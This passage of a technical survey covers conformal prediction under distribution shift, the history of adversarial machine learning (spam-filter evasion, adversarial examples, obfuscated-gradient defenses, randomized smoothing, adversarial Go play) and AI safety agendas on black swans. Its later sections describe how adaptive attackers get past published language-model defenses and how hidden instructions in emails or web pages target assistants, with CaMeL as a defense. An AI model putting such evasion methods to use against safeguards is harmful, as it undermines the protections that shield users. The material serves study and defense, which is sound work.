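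Even with a million calibration cases, the prediction sets may be too large to be useful. If the model gave the correct label a probability of only one in 10,000 in a single case, a target error rate of one in a million can require every set to include all labels with a probability of at least one in 10,000. Schwarzer and Niekum contrast conformal guarantees, which hold at the scale of the calibration data, with extrapolation to deployment scale. Extrapolation requires far fewer cases but makes assumptions about the shape of the tail.

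### Repairs for changing conditions

Coverage can fail under covariate shift, when only the mix of inputs changes. *CLEAR* (2025) gives an example in which intervals meant to cover 90 percent of cases cover at most about 70 percent of those with extreme inputs. If extreme inputs became common, overall coverage would fall toward 70 percent. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, found very large shifts in the scores on the tasks where coverage failed worst. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 on these tasks, where 1 would mean no overlap.

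Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the method to such shifts in 2019 by weighting each calibration score with Shimodaira's density ratio, w(x). The threshold becomes the score at which the accumulated weight reaches a share 1 − α of the total, which includes the new input's weight. This restores the guarantee if the designer knows the weights, but unusual inputs need more data. At 95 percent coverage, the threshold is finite only if the calibration weights total at least 19 times the new input's weight. For the hospital's rare cases, which had a weight of 20, that takes about 380 calibration cases instead of 19.

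When conditions drift gradually, the designer can give recent cases more weight. In 2022 the same group proved that coverage is then at least

1 − α − 2 × (weighted average distance between old cases and the new one)

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is 0.01 throughout, a 95 percent guarantee becomes 93 percent, and a guarantee of at most one error in a million becomes about two in 100. Angelopoulos and Bates tried the approach on weather forecasts, using only a window of recent cases. Coverage recovered quickly after an abrupt change, but they could not measure the distance or therefore calculate a formal bound.

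Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for cases where nobody can describe the shift. The method adjusts its working error rate after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 successes to offset a miss. If the working rate starts at 0.05, six misses in a row push it below zero, and the method then returns every label until the rate rises above zero again.

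The working rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because the method never errs when the rate is below 0 and always errs when it is above 1. Adding up the adjustments over T rounds shows that the observed error rate differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), whatever the data. With a step size of γ = 0.01, the difference after 10,000 rounds is at most about 1 percentage point. Reducing the bound to one in a million with the same step size would take about 100 million rounds.

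Like the regret bounds of online learning, this guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the data. But it is an average over time, so errors may cluster in the most dangerous periods. A system that returned every label in 95 percent of rounds and none in the other 5 percent would also meet a 95 percent guarantee. The method needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, and it enlarges its prediction sets only after errors.

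### Repairs for groups and unequal losses

If the groups are known in advance, the designer can calibrate separately within each one. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe calibrating separately for each true label, which can guarantee 95 percent coverage both among patients who have cancer and among those who do not. Each group needs at least 19 cases. For a condition that affects one person in 1,000, a random sample would need about 19,000 people to contain 19 cases, though a hospital could collect those cases deliberately.

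A new case's group may also be unknown. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate the group and adjusts the threshold to match. The guarantee requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping subgroups. The method tends to return larger sets than necessary when the shift is mild.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced conformal risk control in 2022 to deal with errors of different sizes. The designer chooses a loss between 0 and a maximum B that can only fall as a setting λ becomes more cautious. The algorithm then picks the least cautious λ for which

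average calibration loss ≤ α − (B − α)/n

and this keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below α. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and 1,000 cases, the average calibration loss must be no more than 0.0991. In one application, λ controls how readily a model marks pixels of a medical image as tumor, and the loss is the fraction of the tumor that it misses.

Limiting severe losses requires as much data as limiting rare errors. If a disaster costs 1,000 and the designer wants an expected loss of at most 1, the right-hand side of the formula is negative with fewer than 999 cases, so no setting qualifies. The guarantee still applies to an average, so a 10 percent limit on the missed fraction of tumor allows a model to overlook the whole tumor in one patient out of ten.

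Conformal methods can also set the alarm threshold of an out-of-distribution detector, but the guarantee limits only false alarms. For example, Angelopoulos and Bates calibrated a filter for toxic online comments to flag at most 10 percent of harmless comments. The filter caught 70 percent of the toxic ones, but the guarantee did not cover that rate.

### Guarantees for language models

A language model can phrase an answer in many ways, so researchers have had to redefine what a set should cover. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Victor Quach and colleagues that builds a set of generated responses with a guarantee for the set. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed conformal factuality, which breaks an answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those with the lowest confidence. The method sets the cutoff so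 that, with probability 1 − α, every remaining claim is correct. A strict cutoff can delete so much that the answer is no longer helpful.

The guarantee for factuality is also marginal. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that easy prompts may get more coverage than they need while hard prompts get too little. It uses a compromise by Gibbs and colleagues, who rewrote exact conditional coverage of 1 − α as the requirement that

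E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f of the prompt X, where C is 1 if the set covers a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Allowing only constant functions gives marginal coverage. Allowing functions of a few chosen features, such as the topic, gives a result between marginal and conditional coverage, which protects a hard topic only if one of the features identifies it.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated two methods jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks. Both met the overall target, but only the adaptive method came close to it within each category. Rare and dangerous questions would be a harder test because they would provide far fewer calibration cases.

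Other researchers have the model either answer or abstain. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) controls the error rate among the answers the system gives. A method of this kind can set its cutoff from observed errors, so it does not need the correct probabilities that Chow's rule for rejecting cases requires. The guarantee does not limit how often the system abstains or how much harm its remaining errors do.

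All these guarantees assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. *C-GRPO* (2026), which builds conformal calibration into the training of a language model, calibrated on grade-school mathematics problems with a target coverage of 88 percent. Its theoretical lower bound on coverage weakens as the test questions differ more from the calibration data. Coverage stayed well above the bound even on graduate-level science questions. But a bound that weak is easy to exceed, so this result doesn't show that coverage stayed near 88 percent.

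Coverage can fail even when the prompts stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models with a coverage target of 90 percent. When each model ran with the same settings in calibration and testing, coverage averaged 90.2 percent. The guarantee did not carry over to a different temperature, which controls how random the output is, or to a different numerical precision for the model's parameters. Companies often lower the precision to cut costs, and would have to recalibrate each time they did.

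Recalibration doesn't help against users who write prompts to get past a filter. They choose their prompts after the developer has fixed the threshold and can keep trying until one works, so their prompts are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

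## Adversarial machine learning since 2004

Spammers were choosing their words to get past learned filters about two decades before chatbot users did the same. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that nearly all learning algorithms assume the data do not react to the model. Spam breaks this assumption because spammers rewrite their messages whenever the filters improve. Methods that track gradual change in the data do not solve this problem, since the change depends on the filter.

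### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues gave each side its own costs and gains and worked out the best move for each. Their starting point was naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter, which adds up a score over the words in a message:

score = sum over words of ln[ P(word in spam) / P(word in legitimate mail) ]

The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold. A word ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the score by about 2.3, so a spammer whose message is 10 points over the threshold can get it through by adding five such words. In the experiments, the spammer's payoff fell by one unit for each added word and rose by 20 for each message that got through, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile.

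The adversary-aware filter reverses this calculation. For each message that looks legitimate, it works out which spam messages a spammer could have turned into it, and adds their probabilities to the evidence for spam. Dalvi and colleagues compared the two filters on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list:

| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 2,412 |
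|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter caught 387 spam messages on the standard test and none once the spammer responded. The aware filter recovered nearly all of that loss, but only under the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the ordinary filter exactly and did not suspect its replacement. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and showed that an attacker could efficiently learn enough about a simple filter to defeat it.

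Over repeated rounds of the game between spammer and filter, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The spammer added the words most typical of legitimate mail, which made those words common in spam, so they no longer helped spam get past the filter. Once the spammer dropped them, they became useful again.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to Dalvi's 2004 paper and say that many researchers wrongly date it to 2014. They also distinguish reactive security, where designers respond to attacks they have seen, from proactive security, where designers simulate attacks before release. Simulating attacks can change which model a designer chooses, because the more accurate of two classifiers may degrade faster under attack.

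Biggio, Corona and colleagues proactively tested malware detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), work they first presented in 2013. The detectors classified PDF files by counting certain keywords, and the simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any. With 5 to 10 additions, the attacker almost always got past a linear detector (one that adds up weighted counts). An attacker who had only 100 sample files and the labels the detector gave them did nearly as well as one with full knowledge.

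Neural networks seemed much more robust in the same test, but the test overstated their robustness. The attack followed the gradient, which gives the direction of change that lowers the detector's score fastest. A network's score can be almost flat far from the boundary between its two answers, so the search stopped almost immediately. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the search toward files that resembled legitimate ones, it succeeded far more often.

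### Adversarial examples in deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make image classifiers err by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. They took photographs that a leading network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. With these changes, the network labeled a range of quite different pictures "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples and found one for every image they tried.

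Random noise was far less effective than targeted changes at causing errors. A classifier still identified 51 percent of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but targeted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Good results on randomly chosen tests are therefore almost no evidence that a classifier has no adversarial examples.

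The errors also carried over between models. Changes designed for one small network fooled a second one on 20.3 percent of digits, while random noise 50 percent larger never fooled it. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a substitute model without access to the real system.

### The linear account

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was simple. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does best by moving every input the full distance, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by

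ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × (mean absolute weight)

A small color image has 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps of brightness), the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this shift reverses any answer the model gives with less than 72 percent confidence.

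Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a linear model has 3,072 inputs, every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, and each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the output typically shifts by about 0.017. Targeted changes shift it √3,072, or about 55, times as much, and this factor grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. After targeted changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range per pixel, its error rate was 99 percent.

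The account is less certain for deep networks, which contain many nonlinear steps but would have to behave almost linearly between an image and its altered version for the argument to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured this and found more nonlinearity in the attacker's direction than in random directions, contrary to the assumption. The linear formula describes linear models exactly and produces effective attacks on deep networks, but the success of those attacks does not show that the explanation is correct.

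In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT proposed another explanation: images contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that predict the correct label, and networks learn these patterns because they raise average accuracy. To test this, the researchers trained a network on altered images whose labels looked wrong to people, and it still classified many ordinary images correctly. If this explanation is right, the errors follow from the training objective, and more data of the same kind will not remove them.

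### Training against an attacker

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on altered digits, generating new ones as the network changed. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent, which is consistent with the cancellation argument. When the network trained on altered digits made an error, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

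Their attack took a single step in the direction of the gradient, and networks trained against it often failed against attacks that took several. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT stated the general goal as a minimax problem, which they traced back to Wald:

minimum over θ of E[ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

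Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, which Madry and colleagues approximated by taking several small steps that raised the loss and pulling the image back whenever it moved outside the limit. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. With seven attack steps per update, training takes about eight times as much computation.

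*Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) notes that a model would resist every attack within the stated limit if the value of this objective fell almost to zero. The value has never come close to zero on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the standard set of small color images, adversarial training gave 87 percent accuracy on unaltered images and about 46 percent under attack at 8/255. The same network with ordinary training scored 95 percent on unaltered images and nearly zero under attack.

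The attacker alters each image separately, but the objective averages over images. A network with 46 percent accuracy under attack may therefore have no protection on a particular class of images.

### Why a defense must face an attacker who knows it

Nobody can compute the inner maximum (the highest loss an allowed perturbation can cause) exactly for a large network, so researchers attack the model and report how often it still predicts correctly. This accuracy is an upper limit on the model's robustness. A better attack might find errors that the first one missed, so a weak attack can make a defense look stronger than it is.

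In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. These defenses made the model's score flat, jagged or random, which stopped the attacker's search for errors but did not remove the errors. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues was one of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

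*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises designers to state a defense's threat model precisely enough that others could disprove their claims, and then to try as hard as they can to defeat the defense with attacks built for it. Attacks designed for older defenses provide little evidence of robustness, since the new defense differs from the older ones.

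Any fixed attack produces a fixed distribution of altered inputs, which a defender can train a model to recognize. A real attacker, however, sees how the system behaves and then changes the attack. A claim of robustness also covers every attack within the stated limit, so one successful attack refutes it, even if many others have failed.

Keeping the defense secret does not solve the problem. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, because attackers can study published methods, hire former employees or experiment on the system. They allow a defender to keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by using the system. This permits fresh random numbers for each query but not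 a fixed random quantity added to every output, because anyone who knows what the output should have been can calculate that quantity.

Some designers who followed this guidance still tested their defenses with attacks that were too weak. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defenses from leading conferences, most of which the designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Tramèr's team chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result does not estimate how many published defenses are weak.

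Carlini and colleagues give a reason to look for worst cases even when nobody will attack the system. A failure that occurs once in a billion uses has only about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a million random tests. If a capable adversary searches for that failure and cannot produce it, they argue, this is strong evidence that it will not occur by chance. But the strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the search, and many searches have been poor.

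### What randomized smoothing certifies

A mathematical proof of robustness does not depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University published randomized smoothing, the best-known method of proving robustness that works for large networks, building on earlier work by Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues. The method adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image and records a trained classifier's answer. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer.

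Suppose the classifier gives answer A on a share p of the noisy copies of an image x, where p is more than half. An attacker changes the image by δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof determines how far p could fall in the worst case.

1. Many classifiers would give answer A on a share p of the noisy copies. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the one that loses the most when the image moves by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It answers A on the side from which the attacker starts.
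2. For that side to contain a share p of the noise, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve and converts a share into a number of standard deviations.
3. The attack reduces the distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖. The share of noisy copies with answer A is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. Answer A keeps its majority as long as that share is above one half, which holds whenever

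‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16.

The certificate means that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer to every image within a distance of 1.16 from x. It applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and the certified answer may be wrong. The certificate itself also has a small chance of error, because p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If the network gives the same answer for all of 100,000 copies, p is above 0.99993 with 99.9 percent confidence, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. The largest radius that can be certified with that many copies is therefore about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

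A radius of 1.16 is small. For an image with 3,072 values, it covers a change of 5/255 to every value but not a change of 8/255, which has a length of 1.74. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and changing each by only 1/255 exceeds the radius. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5. Each certificate is a worst-case bound for one image, but the overall result is again an average.

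### Do real attackers make small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a thorough critique from within the field, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defenses assume an unrealistic attacker, who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make changes that people can't detect, and found none. People who stream pirated boxing matches, for example, crop the picture, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers and malware writers create their own material instead of altering a random example.

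The usual motivating example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over. Signs also fall over in storms, so a safe car must already cope with a missing one.

Gilmer and colleagues proposed the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model misclassifies one. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the error rate on ordinary images was about 5 percent without adversarial training and 13 percent with it, so an attacker would need about 20 attempts on average against the undefended network and about eight against the defended one. They also tested the strongest defense for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. It failed every time when they altered only the background, and drawing a random line across the digit typically caused an error within six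 attempts.

Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, disagreed with part of the paper. He thought the share of possible inputs that cause errors was the wrong measure of security, because attackers care how easily they can find and repeat an error. He also wanted designers to weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect an attack. In one comparison, a defense justified its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed the same year that a stronger attack left that defense with almost no accuracy, so the 7.1 percent estimate was too favorable to the defense.

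Carlini and colleagues conceded that rules restricting attackers to small changes are highly limited and do not match real threats well. They defended the rules as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. This is a good reason to treat failure as a warning, but not to assume that a model is secure because it withstands small changes. Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with digits shows how little protection such success can bring.

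Later evidence from industry supported the critics. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who got phishing pages past a commercial detector had used simple tricks, without computing gradients. The critique applies even more strongly to rare accidents, since a fallen sign or an unusual vehicle alters an image far more than any limit on pixel changes would allow.

### Superhuman Go programs

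Go provided a test without artificial limits, because an opponent may make any legal move. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any person. In the final version of the study, their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into serious blunders but otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help during play.

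KataGo had learned by playing millions of games against itself. Self-play trains a program against opponents like itself, and these rarely produced the positions in which KataGo failed. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three remedies: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each of the resulting programs. A defender has more advantages in Go than in most practical applications, because Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games.

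### Images and language models by 2026

Robustness to small changes in images has improved slowly and has required a lot of computation. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255, up from 46 percent in 2017, and about 94 percent on ordinary images. They extrapolated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent as models and datasets grew. People also reached only about 90 percent, because some altered images no longer clearly showed the original object. Public leaderboards such as RobustBench have made it harder to claim progress from tests against weak attacks, though it still happens. Late in 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues reduced a new defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack from a reported 62 percent to no more than 11 percent, and found that, like earlier defenses, it had obscured its gradients.

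A working product may also need protection against manipulated training data and leaks of private information. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 defenses against such threats and tried to combine them. About 30 percent had no public code, and the team got 11 to run in a common system. They tested more than 700 combinations and found that one defense could weaken another and that the order of application mattered. All the tests used a small network on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how the combinations would behave in a commercial system.

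The problem is less well defined for language models. A limit on pixel changes has no obvious equivalent in text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Javier Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that these difficulties make language-model defenses harder to build and evaluate than image defenses, and they warned that another decade of work might bring little progress. Later that year, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

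Developers now combine several layers of defense, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, and paying people to attack the whole system before release. None of these measures provably prevents attacks. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google, took a different approach with CaMeL, a system for assistants that read email or web pages, where a stranger's text may contain hidden instructions. CaMeL uses conventional software to record where each piece of data came from and block any action that a security policy does not allow for data from that source.

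CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test suite with this guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected assistant. The guarantee holds even if an attacker completely fools the language model, because the software, not the model, enforces the policy. CaMeL does not prevent the assistant from giving a false summary of a misleading email, and somebody has to write the policies in advance.

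## Black swans and tail risks in safety agendas since 2016

Systems can also fail when nobody attacks them. Since 2016, several groups have published AI safety research agendas, and each deals in some way with rare, severe failures.

### Accidents and the cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They avoided superintelligence scenarios, which they thought encouraged speculation, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two of the five concern rare failures most directly. One is safe exploration, since the robot might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out cleaning strategies. The other is distributional shift, since the robot might wash a pet with soap the first time it meets one.

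Engineers usually prevent catastrophic exploration with fixed rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues therefore asked researchers to combine risk-sensitive objectives with deep neural networks. They also suggested learning from expert demonstrations, exploring in simulation, and staying in situations from which the system can recover.

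To compare such methods, they proposed a suite of simple environments containing many kinds of catastrophe, each with enough of a pattern for a careful agent to predict it. The variety was meant to stop agents from learning to avoid only one disaster. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) supplied early environments for both problems, and the two learning algorithms tested there struggled to earn the maximum reward in the robustness tasks. Safety Gym, which Amodei also coauthored, contains few catastrophes of the kind they had proposed.

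For distributional shift, the agenda set two requirements: a model should often perform well in new conditions, and it should know when it is performing badly. One way to meet the second is to estimate a model's error rate from unlabeled data. Suppose three systems answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. Let cᵢ be twice the accuracy of system i, minus 1. Two systems agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

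2 × (agreement rate of systems i and j) − 1 = cᵢ × cⱼ

If systems 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then c₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so system 1 is right 90 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. But systems trained on similar data may all misread an overturned truck in the same way. The calculation would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it is least reliable for the shared errors that matter most.

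### Black swans and adversaries

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 list and named four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which covers the institutions and software around a model. Within robustness, it separated adversaries from black swans. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former options trader, uses "black swan" for an event that lies outside prior expectations, has an extreme impact and seems explicable only afterwards.

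The separation matters for testing because designers can write a threat model, however incomplete, for an attacker but not for an event they do not expect. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless thought the two problems might be unified, because a system built to withstand the worst environment an opponent can construct may also cope better with one that is bad by chance. Whether it does depends on what the opponent is allowed to change, so they urged researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender does not know about beforehand.

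"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives examples that range from rare to surprising. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. These cases are unusual, but people would recognize them, so they are tail events rather than black swans. The Flash Crash of 2010 is closer to what Taleb meant by a black swan. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and to one another, wiping about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that matching human performance would not be enough, since people handled the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 badly.

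"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) calls for benchmarks that push systems until they break, including tests that are difficult even for people. It favors "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over mild ones. Simulated data could reproduce the structure of real tail events, and interactive environments could include random shocks that permanently change what happens next, or feed a system's outputs back into its inputs. These simulations could also supply training data. Because designers cannot anticipate everything, models would also have to adapt after release, but an attacker could then corrupt them by feeding them false data.

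Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that developers have incentives to make systems partly robust, but not to prepare them for long-tail events outside prior experience. They offered no measurements to support this. Their main example of competitive pressure was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose unsafe design led to two crashes within five months that killed 346 people. By their account, Boeing cut corners to keep pace with its competitors and pressured inspectors. The case shows a company neglecting safety, but it is weak evidence about events that nobody expects, because the hazard arose from Boeing's own design choices.

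Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and prevents a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost society $500 million. The safeguard saves society an average of $5 million a year. But a company that would go bankrupt after losing $50 million saves itself an average of only $500,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. There is also a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without the disaster, during which a rival that saved the money would look better run. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer knew the probability of the disaster, but nobody knows the probability of a black swan.

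Thomas Dietterich, who complained about average-case accuracy, published *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* in 2017 and an article on robust human organizations in 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues cited the 2018 article for the point that high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, have been relatively successful at avoiding catastrophes. They wanted anomaly detectors to help such organizations by showing how an anomaly arose and whether it was dangerous, while raising few enough false alarms that operators would keep paying attention.

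### Counting nines

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, turned to existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They measured reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

An ImageNet accuracy of 97 percent is 1.5 nines, the 99.997 percent reached with text-generating models is 4.5, and one error in a billion is 9. For ordinary harms, some number of nines is good enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that no number is enough for existential risks, because even one failure is permanent. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, each added nine multiplies the average wait for the first one by ten, for example from 1,000 years to 10,000.

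Nines measure how often failures happen and leave out how bad they are. For severity, Hendrycks and Mazeika used a second formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

In their scheme, robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazard. They noted that nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe, so the ability to cope is zero and their formula gives an infinite risk. They called the formula notional, and it cannot rank such catastrophes because it assigns infinite risk to all of them.

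They also told researchers to weigh a problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and listed a focus on black swans as a sign that a problem is neglected. However, robustness to black swans is not among the twelve problems they recommended. The list does include adversarial robustness, with the lowest rating for neglectedness, and anomaly detection, which they expected to catch "unknown unknowns", or hazards nobody has thought of. Tractability may explain the omission, because they considered a problem more tractable when benchmarks can measure progress on it, and black swans are hard to benchmark.

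### The engineers' list

The National Academies committee came to the problem from safety engineering in 2025. It called for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering, and identified ten gaps in research:

1. Tools for specifying what data a component needs and for collecting them
2. Benchmark datasets for safety-critical tasks
3. Learning algorithms and theory for tasks divided into scenarios
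4. Ways to prevent or detect reliance on correlations that have no causal basis
5. Methods for explaining predictions that work at scale
6. Ways to represent uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the paths of all nearby road users
7. Ways to calibrate that uncertainty
8. Methods for verifying larger networks
9. Evaluation of whole applications, from development through use
10. Metrics and guardrails for particular tasks and operating conditions

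Most of these concern hazards that designers can describe. In the second and third, for example, a scenario that nobody lists adds nothing to the calculated risk. The ninth comes closest to addressing black swans because it includes resilience under unexpected conditions. The committee observed that existing verification proofs cover simple changes to an image, and that these changes often cannot describe a change in the weather. It suggested, as one remedy, training a generative model to learn what weather changes look like and then verifying a network against them.

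### Two formal definitions

Lee and colleagues claimed that misperception can cause black swans even in an unchanging world, and cited the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in 2008, as support. In their account, an official estimate of the bank's capacity to absorb losses stayed at 11.7 percent during its last 72 hours, and only investors' perception of the bank changed.

Lee and colleagues' theory compares the real world with a person's picture of it. Both contain the same states and actions, but the picture distorts probabilities and rewards. A black swan is a combination of state and action that the person believes impossible and whose reward they overestimate. Lee and colleagues proved that the distortions they consider do not change the best policy if there is only one decision or there are only two states, but the distortions can change it when there are three states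 and two steps.

The psychology behind the theory is less secure. Lee and colleagues say most people would pay 15 to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, although the average loss is 10. Such people overweight the rare loss, but the paper's distortion functions underweight rare losses and would lead people to refuse the insurance. "Unchanging" is also a weak condition in their scheme, because any black swan qualifies if the period is short enough.

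Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, defined a black swan by how much a mistaken picture costs. Let V be a policy's expected total reward in the real world. The gap is

Δ = V(truly best policy) − V(policy that looks best in the picture)

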